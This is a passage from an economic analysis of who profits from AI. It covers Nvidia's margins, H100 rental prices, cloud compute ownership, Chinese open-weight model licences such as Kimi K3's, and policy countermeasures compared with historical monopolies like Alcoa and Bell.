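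Raschka's figures support this second view so far. The lag of the leading open-weight models at release did not clearly increase between 2024 and late 2026. If feedback from AI research were already strong, the leaders should have been pulling further ahead. However, Raschka compares only models that the public can use. If Anthropic's staff are still two and a half months ahead of their customers, Kimi K3.1 Pro was between five and six months behind the models the staff were using. The feedback may also be too recent to show in the figures, since OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026.

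When several developers have similarly capable models, they are unlikely all to withhold their best ones. If the others held back, any one of them could charge a high price as the only seller, so they would need an agreement to keep withholding. Firms with competing technologies face the same incentive in Arora and Fosfuri's model of licensing, where each gains by selling a licence even though all would earn more if none did. A single developer with a long lead could, without any agreement, sell a weaker model at a high price and keep its strongest for its own research.

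Big Technology predicts that if models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to the companies that build the best products on them and to those that own the compute.

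## The owners of AI chips and data centres

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in its quarter to 25 October 2026. Anthropic made a small operating loss at about the same time, although its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. These two companies' results already fit Big Technology's prediction that much of the profit from AI will go to the owners of compute.

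### From the chip to the user

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Server makers build the chips into machines, together with memory from a few other manufacturers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle buy the machines, put them in data centres and rent them out. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent the machines to train models and answer users, who pay by subscription or by the token. Google does most of this itself, with its own chips (TPUs), data centres and Gemini models.

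The table compares the two companies. Nvidia's results come from Nvidia, and its commitments come from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Anthropic's figures come from the November securities filing that Fortune reported.

| | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $17 billion |
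| Revenue a year earlier | $57.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Operating result | $77.5 billion profit | $0.567 billion loss |
| Net result | $65.3 billion profit | $23.3 billion loss |
| Future commitments | $540 billion, to suppliers and customers | about $895 billion, mostly for compute |

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so it charged almost four times the roughly $29 billion that its goods cost it. The difference isn't all rent, but operating expenses, which include research, were only $9.2 billion. If these had been three times as high, Nvidia would still have made an operating profit of about $59 billion. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter. Even allowing for the chip companies that failed, it is hard to believe that profits this large were necessary to bring the chips into use.

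Anthropic's operating loss is a better guide to its business than its net loss, most of which was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, or almost 60 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so the chip shortage was costing it money that went to cloud companies. Its future commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If those contracts fix the price, Anthropic will keep paying today's rates after chips get cheaper.

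Cloud companies also earn money when they sell a developer's model to their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 per cent of the revenue from such sales of its models as its own, but it didn't pay for the compute.

Users probably keep a large part of the gain. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that AI tools could be worth five to ten times what they cost, and that its own staff had used billions of tokens in a week at about $5 per million. SemiAnalysis is an enthusiastic customer and didn't measure the value systematically. If its estimate is roughly right, developers and chip owners together collect much less than their products are worth to users.

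### Who owns the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share alone at about 25 per cent, three quarters of it from TPUs. The other four relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

Owning AI chips is quite different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* lists the main suppliers.

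| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Who mostly owns it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI notes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

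The five owners' combined share is high, but none of them comes close to the 90 per cent of new aluminium that Alcoa once supplied. Five owners would find it hard to keep prices up by agreement, so any rent the cloud companies earn is more likely to come from a shortage.

### What it costs to rent a chip

The rental price of Nvidia's H100 rose even though Nvidia released the chip in 2022 and has since replaced it with faster ones. The table combines SemiAnalysis' index of one-year contracts with data from *Nvidia's Old H100 Becomes Scarce Too* (Jeong, 2026), *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı).

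| Date | Measure | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 |
| Early September 2026 | Rentals on the trading platform Ornn (Jeong) | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals from smaller clouds (EconoTimes) | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised prices (EconoTimes) | $3.53 |
| November 2026 | Advertised prices (Sarı) | $3.92 |

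The rows measure different things, so the drop between September and October may not be real. Comparing each measure with its own earlier values is safer. SemiAnalysis' contract price rose 38 per cent in five months. Ornn's price rose 22 per cent in the month to early September, although it swung between about $2.50 and more than $3 during that time. The newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported that the H100's price rose nearly 60 per cent over the year to November.

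By March 2026 the cloud companies could also ask for larger advance payments and longer contracts, and choose start dates that suited them. Some of the larger specialist clouds stopped renting out single machines. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 older Nvidia chips, half the providers it asked had none left, and customers elsewhere had already booked all the capacity due before August or September. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent on 1 October.

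These terms favour large developers, which sign for four or five years and can pay in advance. Small firms and universities are more likely to want a few chips for a few weeks. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet the parts, which United Shoe's lessees could not do, and this leakage helped smaller users a little.

### Scarcity rent

Scarcity rent is the income an owner earns because supply can't grow fast enough to meet demand, even if nobody is withholding supply. In 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 H100 chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, or roughly $28,600 each. If a cloud company rents out an H100 it already owns for a full year, the chip brings in about $14,900 at $1.70 an hour and $20,600 at $2.35. The chip costs no more to run at the higher price, so most of the extra $5,700 is scarcity rent.

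Other companies in the supply chain also profited from the shortage. SemiAnalysis estimated that in early 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Nvidia's gross margin barely changed, from 73.4 per cent to 74.8 per cent over a year, so the company either passed on its higher costs or offset them with more profitable products.

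Nvidia may be charging less than it could. It said in August that it could supply only about 70 per cent of what customers wanted (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*). In the running example, where demand is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 10, suppose a chip seller can make 42 units and charges 40. Buyers want 60 units and get 42, which is 70 per cent. The seller earns 42 × 30 = 1,260. It could have charged 58 and still sold all 42, so the buyers who get chips gain at least 18 a unit, or 756 in total, which they can collect by renting the chips out. Nvidia's customers may be earning a rent of this kind. But buyers who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they need, so the true shortage may be smaller.

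### Has anyone held back supply?

In this example, a seller who can make only 42 units has no reason to restrict output, because even a monopolist would want to sell 45. The seller restricts output only if it could make more than 45 and chooses not to. Nvidia's high margin therefore doesn't show whether it would restrict supply if it had chips to spare.

So far Nvidia has been trying to make more chips. It signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, expected supply to remain the bottleneck until at least January 2028 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*, 2026). In November, she raised the forecast for revenue growth in the year to January 2028 to 75 per cent (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*,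 2026). Growth doesn't rule out exclusion, since Alcoa also grew quickly while keeping rivals out, but it is evidence against a deliberate shortage.

When server prices jumped in early 2026, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres, which tightened the rental market further. SemiAnalysis attributes the cutbacks to lower expected returns on the more expensive machines, which would discourage any firm, with or without market power. Large developers also renewed their leases on old chips instead of letting them return to the market. They needed the chips, but the effect on small customers was the same as if they had hoarded them.

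### Do cloud companies favour their own models?

Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also train their own models, so they may have a motive to withhold chips from rivals (foreclosure). The chip shortage reduces the cost of doing so, because Google could turn Anthropic away and still rent out every chip.

Google has not withheld compute from Anthropic, even though Claude competes with Gemini. It is one of Anthropic's two main suppliers, and at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about three quarters as much compute as DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the largest clouds all host competitors' models. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to two rival developers, Anthropic and Google. Selling to rivals can be profitable when they are growing fast, and Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic.

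The public record contains no clear case of a cloud company withholding compute from a rival developer. Outsiders would struggle to notice a milder preference, such as Google giving DeepMind the newest chips first, because Google and Microsoft don't publish how they divide their chips between cloud customers, their own researchers and products such as search. Epoch AI can't say which use is largest.

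### Complementary assets

Compute could protect the largest technology companies even if they never refuse a customer. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applies the economist David Teece's idea that an innovator's profits depend on whether others can copy the innovation and on who controls the complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to make money from the innovation, such as factories, sales networks or a trusted brand.

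Azoulay and colleagues expect the lasting barrier to competition in AI to be complementary assets, the other things a company needs to profit from the technology. They name six: compute, the systems for serving models to users, safety procedures, control over benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate. Large companies would own most of these, and newcomers would mainly build applications on top of their models. Azoulay and colleagues don't expect patents to be much of a barrier, because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and much of the rest is standard science. Secrecy and know-how protect a developer for a while, but engineers change jobs and take what they know with them.

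Openness would do little to change this, in their view. When Meta published the weights of its Llama models, it kept the chips it needed to train the next version. They compare this to insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the synthetic market more than two decades after the patents on their formulations expired.

The prediction about concentration has held up for compute, where the five largest owners' share has grown, but less well for models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and still lead the field, because a developer with enough money can rent it. A complementary asset excludes newcomers only if its owners refuse to rent it or charge so much that the newcomer can't earn a profit. Moonshot also fits the prediction poorly. Only about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 went to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*),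 but Moonshot's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one in December. Distillation may explain some of that, in which case it is easier for a developer to work around a shortage of compute than to get more of it.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for openness was a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away for its own reasons. In 2024 that company was Meta, but Meta now offers its newest model only through an API, and Nvidia has taken its place.

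### Why Nvidia pays for open models

Chips and models are complements, because a user needs both to get an answer. The seller of one earns more when the other is cheap. In the running example, suppose each answer needs a model and one unit of chip time, and users care only about the total price. The chip time costs its seller 10 to provide, and the model costs its developer nothing extra to supply.

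If a single chip seller and a single developer each set their own most profitable price, the chip seller charges 40 per answer and the developer 30. Users pay 70 and buy 30 answers, and each company earns 900. If an equally good open model is free, the chip seller charges 55, so users pay 55 instead of 70 and buy 45 answers, and the chip seller earns 2,025. It would therefore pay up to 1,125 to make the model free. The chip seller gains even if it has only enough chips for 30 answers. It could then charge the full 70, including the 30 that used to go to the developer, and earn 1,800.

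Competition between developers already holds down the price of models, so in practice Nvidia gains less than this. The sums it is spending are also small by its standards. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists $13 billion for the model-hosting company Hugging Face, $7 billion for a project of the AI company Poolside, and $26 billion over five years for open models and the infrastructure behind them. The $26 billion comes to $5.2 billion a year, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's latest annualised net income.

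Tunguz describes open weights as Nvidia's defence against its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia's largest four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and early 2026. Several of them also design their own chips. If the best models were available only from a few companies that ran them on their own chips, Nvidia would lose sales. Open models can run in any data centre, including those of smaller clouds that buy only from Nvidia.

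Nvidia gains from free models but would lose from free chip designs, so its interest in openness is limited. As the owner of Hugging Face, it could also steer developers towards models that run best on its hardware, though it has not done so. Other developers are adding conditions to their models. Tunguz reports that the Chinese company Z.ai requires cloud hosts with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they can sell access to its latest flagship open model.

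### If compute could do all the work

Some economists expect the owners of compute to collect most of the economy's income, for a reason unrelated to today's shortage. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. As compute expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. An hour of human work is then worth only as much as the compute that could replace it.

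In a simplified version, one unit of compute does as much as one worker, and there are 100 workers. With 100 units of compute, workers produce and earn half of total income. With 900 units they earn 10 per cent, and with 9,900 units 1 per cent. Their wage stays the same throughout, while income per person rises fiftyfold, and the growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

The result depends on AI being able to do all the essential work. If growth still required something only people could do, that work would become more valuable as everything else got cheaper, and the people who did it could earn a large share of income. Buyers may also prefer a human teacher or nurse for reasons other than skill. The result also depends on compute continuing to expand. If electricity or land for data centres ran short first, their owners would collect more of the income.

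Restrepo's result is also about income in general, much of which need not be rent. If anyone could build a data centre, competition would push the rental price of compute down to its cost, and the owners would earn an ordinary return on a very large investment. Pension funds and governments could own some of the data centres, or governments could tax the income from them. Nvidia's current profits come from a shortage and a technical lead, so they aren't evidence that the economy is moving towards the one Restrepo describes.

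### What would erode the rents

Rival chips are the most direct threat to Nvidia. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026), Tunguz calculates that $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre sales went to large cloud companies that are building their own chips. The other $47.5 billion went to smaller clouds and AI developers, which mostly don't build their own. Nvidia has helped to finance those smaller customers but recently tightened the terms, and their share of its sales fell from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter. The investment bank Evercore expects Google to sell $113 billion of TPUs in 2028, according to EconoTimes, which is slightly more than Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter of 2026.

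New capacity will reduce scarcity rents if it arrives faster than demand grows. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the amount sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, growth in total compute will slow to the same rate. OpenAI's use of compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so demand from developers could keep the market tight for some time.

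Rental contracts suggest that customers expect prices to ease somewhat. The price of renting Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose 28 per cent between May and November 2026 for immediate use, 22 per cent for a 12-month contract and 14 per cent for a 24-month one, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia B200 Spot Rental Price Up 28% in Half a Year*. If the 12-month and 24-month contracts cost the same per hour in May, the implied price of the second year of a 24-month contract rose only about 6 per cent.

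Demand could also weaken. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in recent weeks. This is consistent with the indices above, which compare November with a date months earlier and so could easily miss a recent fall.

Tighter credit would hurt Nvidia but make the chips cloud companies already have in their data centres more valuable, because companies that can't borrow buy fewer new servers. Sing Tao Daily reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen by almost half from their October peak while H100 rents rose, and that some analysts blamed tighter lending for the higher rents. The shares had also fallen after the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal in November, so their price is a poor measure of demand for chips.

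Developers have started to buy compute instead of renting it. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes this change as the labs becoming hyperscalers, the industry's word for the largest cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A developer that owns its chips keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a cloud company, but it also bears the loss if rental prices fall, as it would under a long fixed-price contract.

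## Which countermeasures widened access

The table lists the six historical cases beside the four current ones. The years are rough because they run from when the holder gained control (for the British machines, from the inventor's patent) until excluded users or firms first got substantial access.

| Case | What was controlled | How access was limited | Measure taken | Years until access widened | Strength of evidence |
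|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's engine | Separate condenser | Patent and lawsuits | Expiry in 1800 | 31 | Good on engine counts, disputed on lost progress |
| British textile machines | Machines, plans, skilled workers | Export and emigration bans | Emigration and copying, then repeal | 5 (jenny), 21 (water frame) | Good on single transfers, poor on smuggling |
| United Shoe | Shoe machinery | Leases with charges for leaving | Sale option in 1953, divestiture in 1969 | 54 to 70 | Fair: market shares but no prices |
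| Bell System | Patents and equipment purchases | Royalties, closed purchasing | Transistor licences, free patents, FCC rulings, break-up | 5 (transistor), 57 (customers' own telephones) | Good: comparison groups |
| Aluminium | Smelters, ore, power | Contracts, then early expansion | Federal loan, then government plants for entrants | 32 (from 1909) | Good on entry, poor on prices |
| HIV medicines | Drug patents | High prices, patent lawsuits | Generic copies, donor money, patent pool | About 5 to a cheap offer, 14 to 7.6 million patients | Good on prices, fair on each measure's share |
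| Claude Mythos | Anthropic's strongest model | Approved organisations only | Developer's own release, with safeguards | 0.2 (hacking and some biology still closed) | Good on dates, poor on motive |
| Cursor | OpenAI's new models | Notice to end supply | New contract | 0.3 | Good on dates, poor on foreclosure |
| In-house models | Unreleased models | Staff use only | None | 0.2 to 0.3 | Rough estimates |
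| AI chips | Chips and data centres | High prices, long contracts | New capacity, rival chips | Not yet | Good on prices, no sign of deliberate shortage |

Access to AI models widened within months, while in most of the older cases it took decades. But the developers ended these restrictions themselves, by selling more widely or signing a new contract. No court or government forced them to, so the AI cases provide little evidence about how well any countermeasure would work.

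### Expiry

The expiry of Watt's patent helped the Cornish mines at once because other engineers already knew how to build his engine. In aluminium, patent expiry did not increase competition because newcomers lacked a smelter and cheap power.

AI has no counterpart to patent expiry, because closed developers rely on secrecy, which has no fixed term. A government could imitate expiry by requiring developers to publish the weights of each model after, say, a year. This would change little for most users. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, so a year-old closed model would already be worse than one that anyone can download.

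### Compulsory licensing

Compulsory licences widened use when the licensees could make the product and sell it freely, as with the German chemical patents, but they did little for telephone equipment.

In AI, an order would have to cover the model weights. The EU's Data Act currently requires cloud providers to help customers who want to leave, but Article 30(6) lets providers withhold trade secrets and anything protected by intellectual property rights. Gauci concludes in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that the act offers no route to model weights or training data.

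Even if a government got the weights, the licensee would still have to run them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Moonshot Calls Kimi K3 a Model Everyone Can Use* (Zhang, 2026) puts the minimum cost of running it at about 2 million yuan. A government can also limit a drug licence to one country and let it lapse, but it can't recall weights once someone has posted them online, which matters a great deal if the model is good at hacking.

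Ordering a developer to sell access through an API avoids most of these problems, since the developer keeps the weights, runs the machines and can still refuse dangerous requests. The remaining problem is how to stop the developer from giving its rivals worse service.

### Rules on how suppliers treat rivals

Besanson proposes such rules under the name Neutral Inference (inference means running a trained model to answer requests). They have four parts:

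- **Service.** A supplier could not give its own applications materially better service than comparable API customers. It would publish response times and error rates, and auditors would check them.
- **Routing.** When its assistant chooses between tools, the supplier would keep a record of the options, the choice and any commercial interest in it.
- **Terms.** It could not charge rivals more than similar customers, or punish customers for also using another supplier.
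- **Restricted tiers.** It would have to meet the three conditions that Besanson applied to Mythos.

The rules would cover only suppliers that score above 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1, for how much customers depend on them, how widely they compete with those customers and how hard it is for customers to switch. There must also be evidence of discrimination, either a measured service gap above 0.1, or inadequate transparency together with a tier gap and excluded share that multiply to more than 0.2.

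Besanson lists Google and OpenAI as meeting all four conditions, but the service gaps behind that judgement were modelled rather than measured. The largest gap possible for OpenAI in the model, 0.094, is just below the threshold.

Besanson also argues against requiring perfectly equal service, because companies build better infrastructure partly to benefit their own products. Besanson suggests tolerating a gap of 0.10 to 0.15. With a limit of 0.15, a supplier that came under the rules because of a gap of 0.12 could keep that gap.

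Neutral Inference would probably have done little for Cursor, since its new owner's record of copying was a fair reason to treat it differently from other customers. Its rules would be more useful against an unannounced slowdown, which customers can't easily detect for themselves.

This kind of rule has some historical support, since Alcoa left the independent mills a better margin once the Justice Department began to investigate. Besanson thinks competition and regulators' attention had a similar effect on Microsoft, which turned to models from several developers in March 2026. The 1953 decree that regulated United Shoe's leases was less successful, since the company stayed dominant.

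### Break-ups and the right to leave

Breaking up a company worked best where it owned its buyers, as Bell did. Requiring United Shoe to offer its machines for sale was much less effective, because United still set the price.

Separating an AI developer from its applications would remove its reason to favour them. Besanson would keep this as a last resort, because it would lose the savings from running both together. An antitrust case would also take so long that the court would be ruling on models nobody uses any more. Besanson expects such a case to take 5 to 10 years, and the government's first Bell case took 7 and its last United Shoe case 22.

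The 1953 decree also made it cheaper for shoe factories to end their leases, and the Data Act does something similar for cloud customers. Customers can start a move with at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete it within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The provider may charge what the move costs it until 12 January 2027, after which it may not charge for the move.

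Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists the switching costs that will remain. Customers may still owe ordinary service fees, transfer charges if they run two clouds side by side, and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. They also have to pay engineers to reconnect and test their software. The early-exit penalties that the act leaves in place look a lot like the charges that kept shoe factories with United.

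Gauci thinks the switching rules probably cover model APIs that businesses pay for by the token, because those customers are in effect buying computing. The rules probably don't cover consumer chatbots, since their users pay for answers, much as streaming subscribers pay for music.

Where the rules apply, they still don't address the instructions, tests and staff experience that tie a business to one model even when it has little data to move. Xu and colleagues treat this experience as the source of lock-in, and a ban on switching charges doesn't let the business transfer it to another model. The rules also don't help a customer whose supplier stops serving it, as Constantin pointed out about Cursor.

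The EU may soon loosen these rules. According to slides by Götz (2026), an April 2026 draft from the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would exempt contracts signed before 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties. The limits on charges would stay, and the exemption would not cover basic infrastructure such as rented servers. In October, the Council announced its agreed position on the wider package in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

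### Public capacity

The government ended Alcoa's monopoly by selling war plants to Reynolds and Kaiser. This worked because the government owned so much of the aluminum industry's capacity, but the sale left only three producers.

In AI, public computing programmes come closest to a countermeasure that widened access. Xu and colleagues mention the EU's AI Factories initiative, which helps European developers get access to computing infrastructure. In 2024 the United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, to give researchers computing time contributed by agencies and companies. The EU has also turned to a Cloud and AI Development Act, which Euronews reported had a mixed reception (*EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, 2026).

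None of this is close to the wartime scale. The US government spent about $620 million on aluminium plants, 2.8 times the $225 million that Alcoa spent. Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026, so public spending at the same ratio would be about $2.1 trillion. A public programme of $10 billion a year would be 1.3 per cent of the companies' projected investment. That could still make a large difference to universities, but it would not create a new frontier developer.

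The chip shortage is a further obstacle. The wartime government added smelters that would not otherwise have existed, but while chips are scarce, a government that buys them mostly takes compute from other buyers instead of increasing the total supply.

Governments could instead subsidise the use of AI models, but the developer can respond by raising its price. Suppose a developer charges a business 10 a unit and the government starts paying 2 of it. If the developer raises its price to 13, the business pays 11 and is worse off. Xu and colleagues find that this can happen when the developer had been keeping its price low to build up the customer's experience with its model. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits the developers, the business and its users, so the finding is mainly a reason to design subsidies carefully.

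### Patent pools and open weights

The Medicines Patent Pool worked in poor countries, where patent holders gave up little income, but often left out middle-income ones.

The closest thing in AI is an open-weight model whose licence requires only large hosts to pay. Kimi K3 shows why a developer might choose this. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand overwhelmed its computing capacity. On 27 July it published the weights, and Willison (2026) found seven companies already selling access to K3 through one marketplace. Within about ten days, the model reached customers Moonshot couldn't serve.

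The licence on Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone use, change and resell K3 for free, with one main exception. A company must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it sells access to models and its whole group has earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt.

The test counts the group's total revenue, not its revenue from K3. Zhou (2026) points out in *Open-Source Models Don't Want Everyone to Use Them for Free* that it exempts a start-up with $19 million in revenue from selling model access but can apply to a giant cloud company that has only just begun to offer K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every platform that resells models exceeds it. SiliconFlow, which Zhou describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, is an exception, with revenue of about $7.7 million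 in 2025.

Other Chinese developers have written similar conditions, mostly for their flagship models. The table draws on Zhou, Moonshot AI and noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian company's summary of the licence.

| Model | Hosts affected | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Group revenue above $20 million | Separate agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | Revenue above $20 million | Separate agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Revenue above $50 million | Separate agreement |
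| GLM-5.3 | Group revenue above $10 billion | Security review by Z.ai |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | None | Standard permissive licence |

Restrictions have moved in both directions. MiniMax's M3 licence is looser than the one for its previous model, M2.7, which banned all commercial use. DeepSeek kept its permissive licence but raised its own API price at peak hours by 350 per cent, which it could do only if other hosts struggled to undercut it.

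Moonshot wants up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi Asks Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% Share*. In August the talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not yet agreed on how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot has signed similar deals with some smaller clouds, but Zhou found no sign yet of significant income from those deals.

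More than ten companies now host K3, and most charge about the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Wallstreetcn finds this odd because their costs must differ. There is no evidence that Moonshot sets these prices. Scarce chips or a revenue share could keep them high. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $6 at these rates. If the host's cost were $4.20 and competition left it no profit, it would charge $4.20 without a revenue share and $6 with a 30 per cent share.

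Such a share can keep the price up no matter how many hosts offer the model, like the royalty in the single-seller example. K3 is still cheap for a strong model, since the same job costs $16 on Claude Fable 5.2.

Donors paid for the pills that generic firms made under the pool, but K3's users have no equivalent funding. A small company or a university can download K3 without paying a licence fee, but it still has to find the money for chips.

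### Imitation

Copying widened access most where it took little skill, as with the spinning jenny, or where the law allowed it, as with HIV drugs in India.

Distillation is the AI version, and its main obstacle is now political. On 22 July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. The same day a White House technology official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Claude Fable and of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers. Phoenix's *Is Kimi Coming Through Customs Too?* (2026) reports both statements and Moonshot's denial, in which the company credited its own improvements in model design.

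A blacklisting could keep American clouds from hosting K3 even though the weights are already public. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the wider argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open-weight models altogether. Two days after Bessent's remark, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed a public letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights too early. By Zhang's count, the letter had 133 signatories by 28 July, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

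The signatures match commercial interests fairly closely. Nvidia and the cloud providers sell the computing that open models run on, while Anthropic sells almost only closed models. OpenAI fits this pattern less well. Krywko reports that its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had just warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Moonshot's critics may well be right about the copying, but a ban would also protect American developers from a competitor that charges less than half as much.

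### The case against intervention

Any measure that opens a technology reduces what the next inventor can expect to earn. Bell and the German chemical firms kept inventing after they lost patents, but neither had much reason to expect another such loss. A standing rule would give AI developers reason to expect repeated losses. Developers also earn far less from AI than Nvidia does. Neutral Inference, compulsory access and forced release would all reduce developers' income while leaving the rent on chips unchanged or even higher.

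Intervention can also strengthen the companies already ahead, because large developers can afford auditors, identity checks and lawyers more easily than start-ups can. Rules can discourage a dominant firm from helping competitors, as when Alcoa's lawyers advised it not to help Reynolds.

A rule requiring full openness might raise prices. In Xu and colleagues' theoretical model, full openness can make a rival's AI model so easy to adopt that a developer stops charging a low fee to keep the customer and charges a high one while it can. The customer then adapts the AI model less, and this loss can outweigh the later gain from easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. It can disappear if customers can carry their experience from one AI model to another, so tools that work with any model may be a safer policy goal than a disclosure rule.

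The most serious objection to wider access is that it includes attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

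Even if Z.ai had given the model to chosen defenders for those two weeks, Commey's formula with its baseline values implies that only 9 per cent of them would have been protected in time, against 60 per cent with a six-month window. The licence's security review doesn't make up for the short window, because it applies only to hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue, which are probably the most careful ones. Open weights do help some defenders, as they helped Hugging Face's engineers in July. But Z.ai can't switch off GLM-5.3 the way Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours in June.
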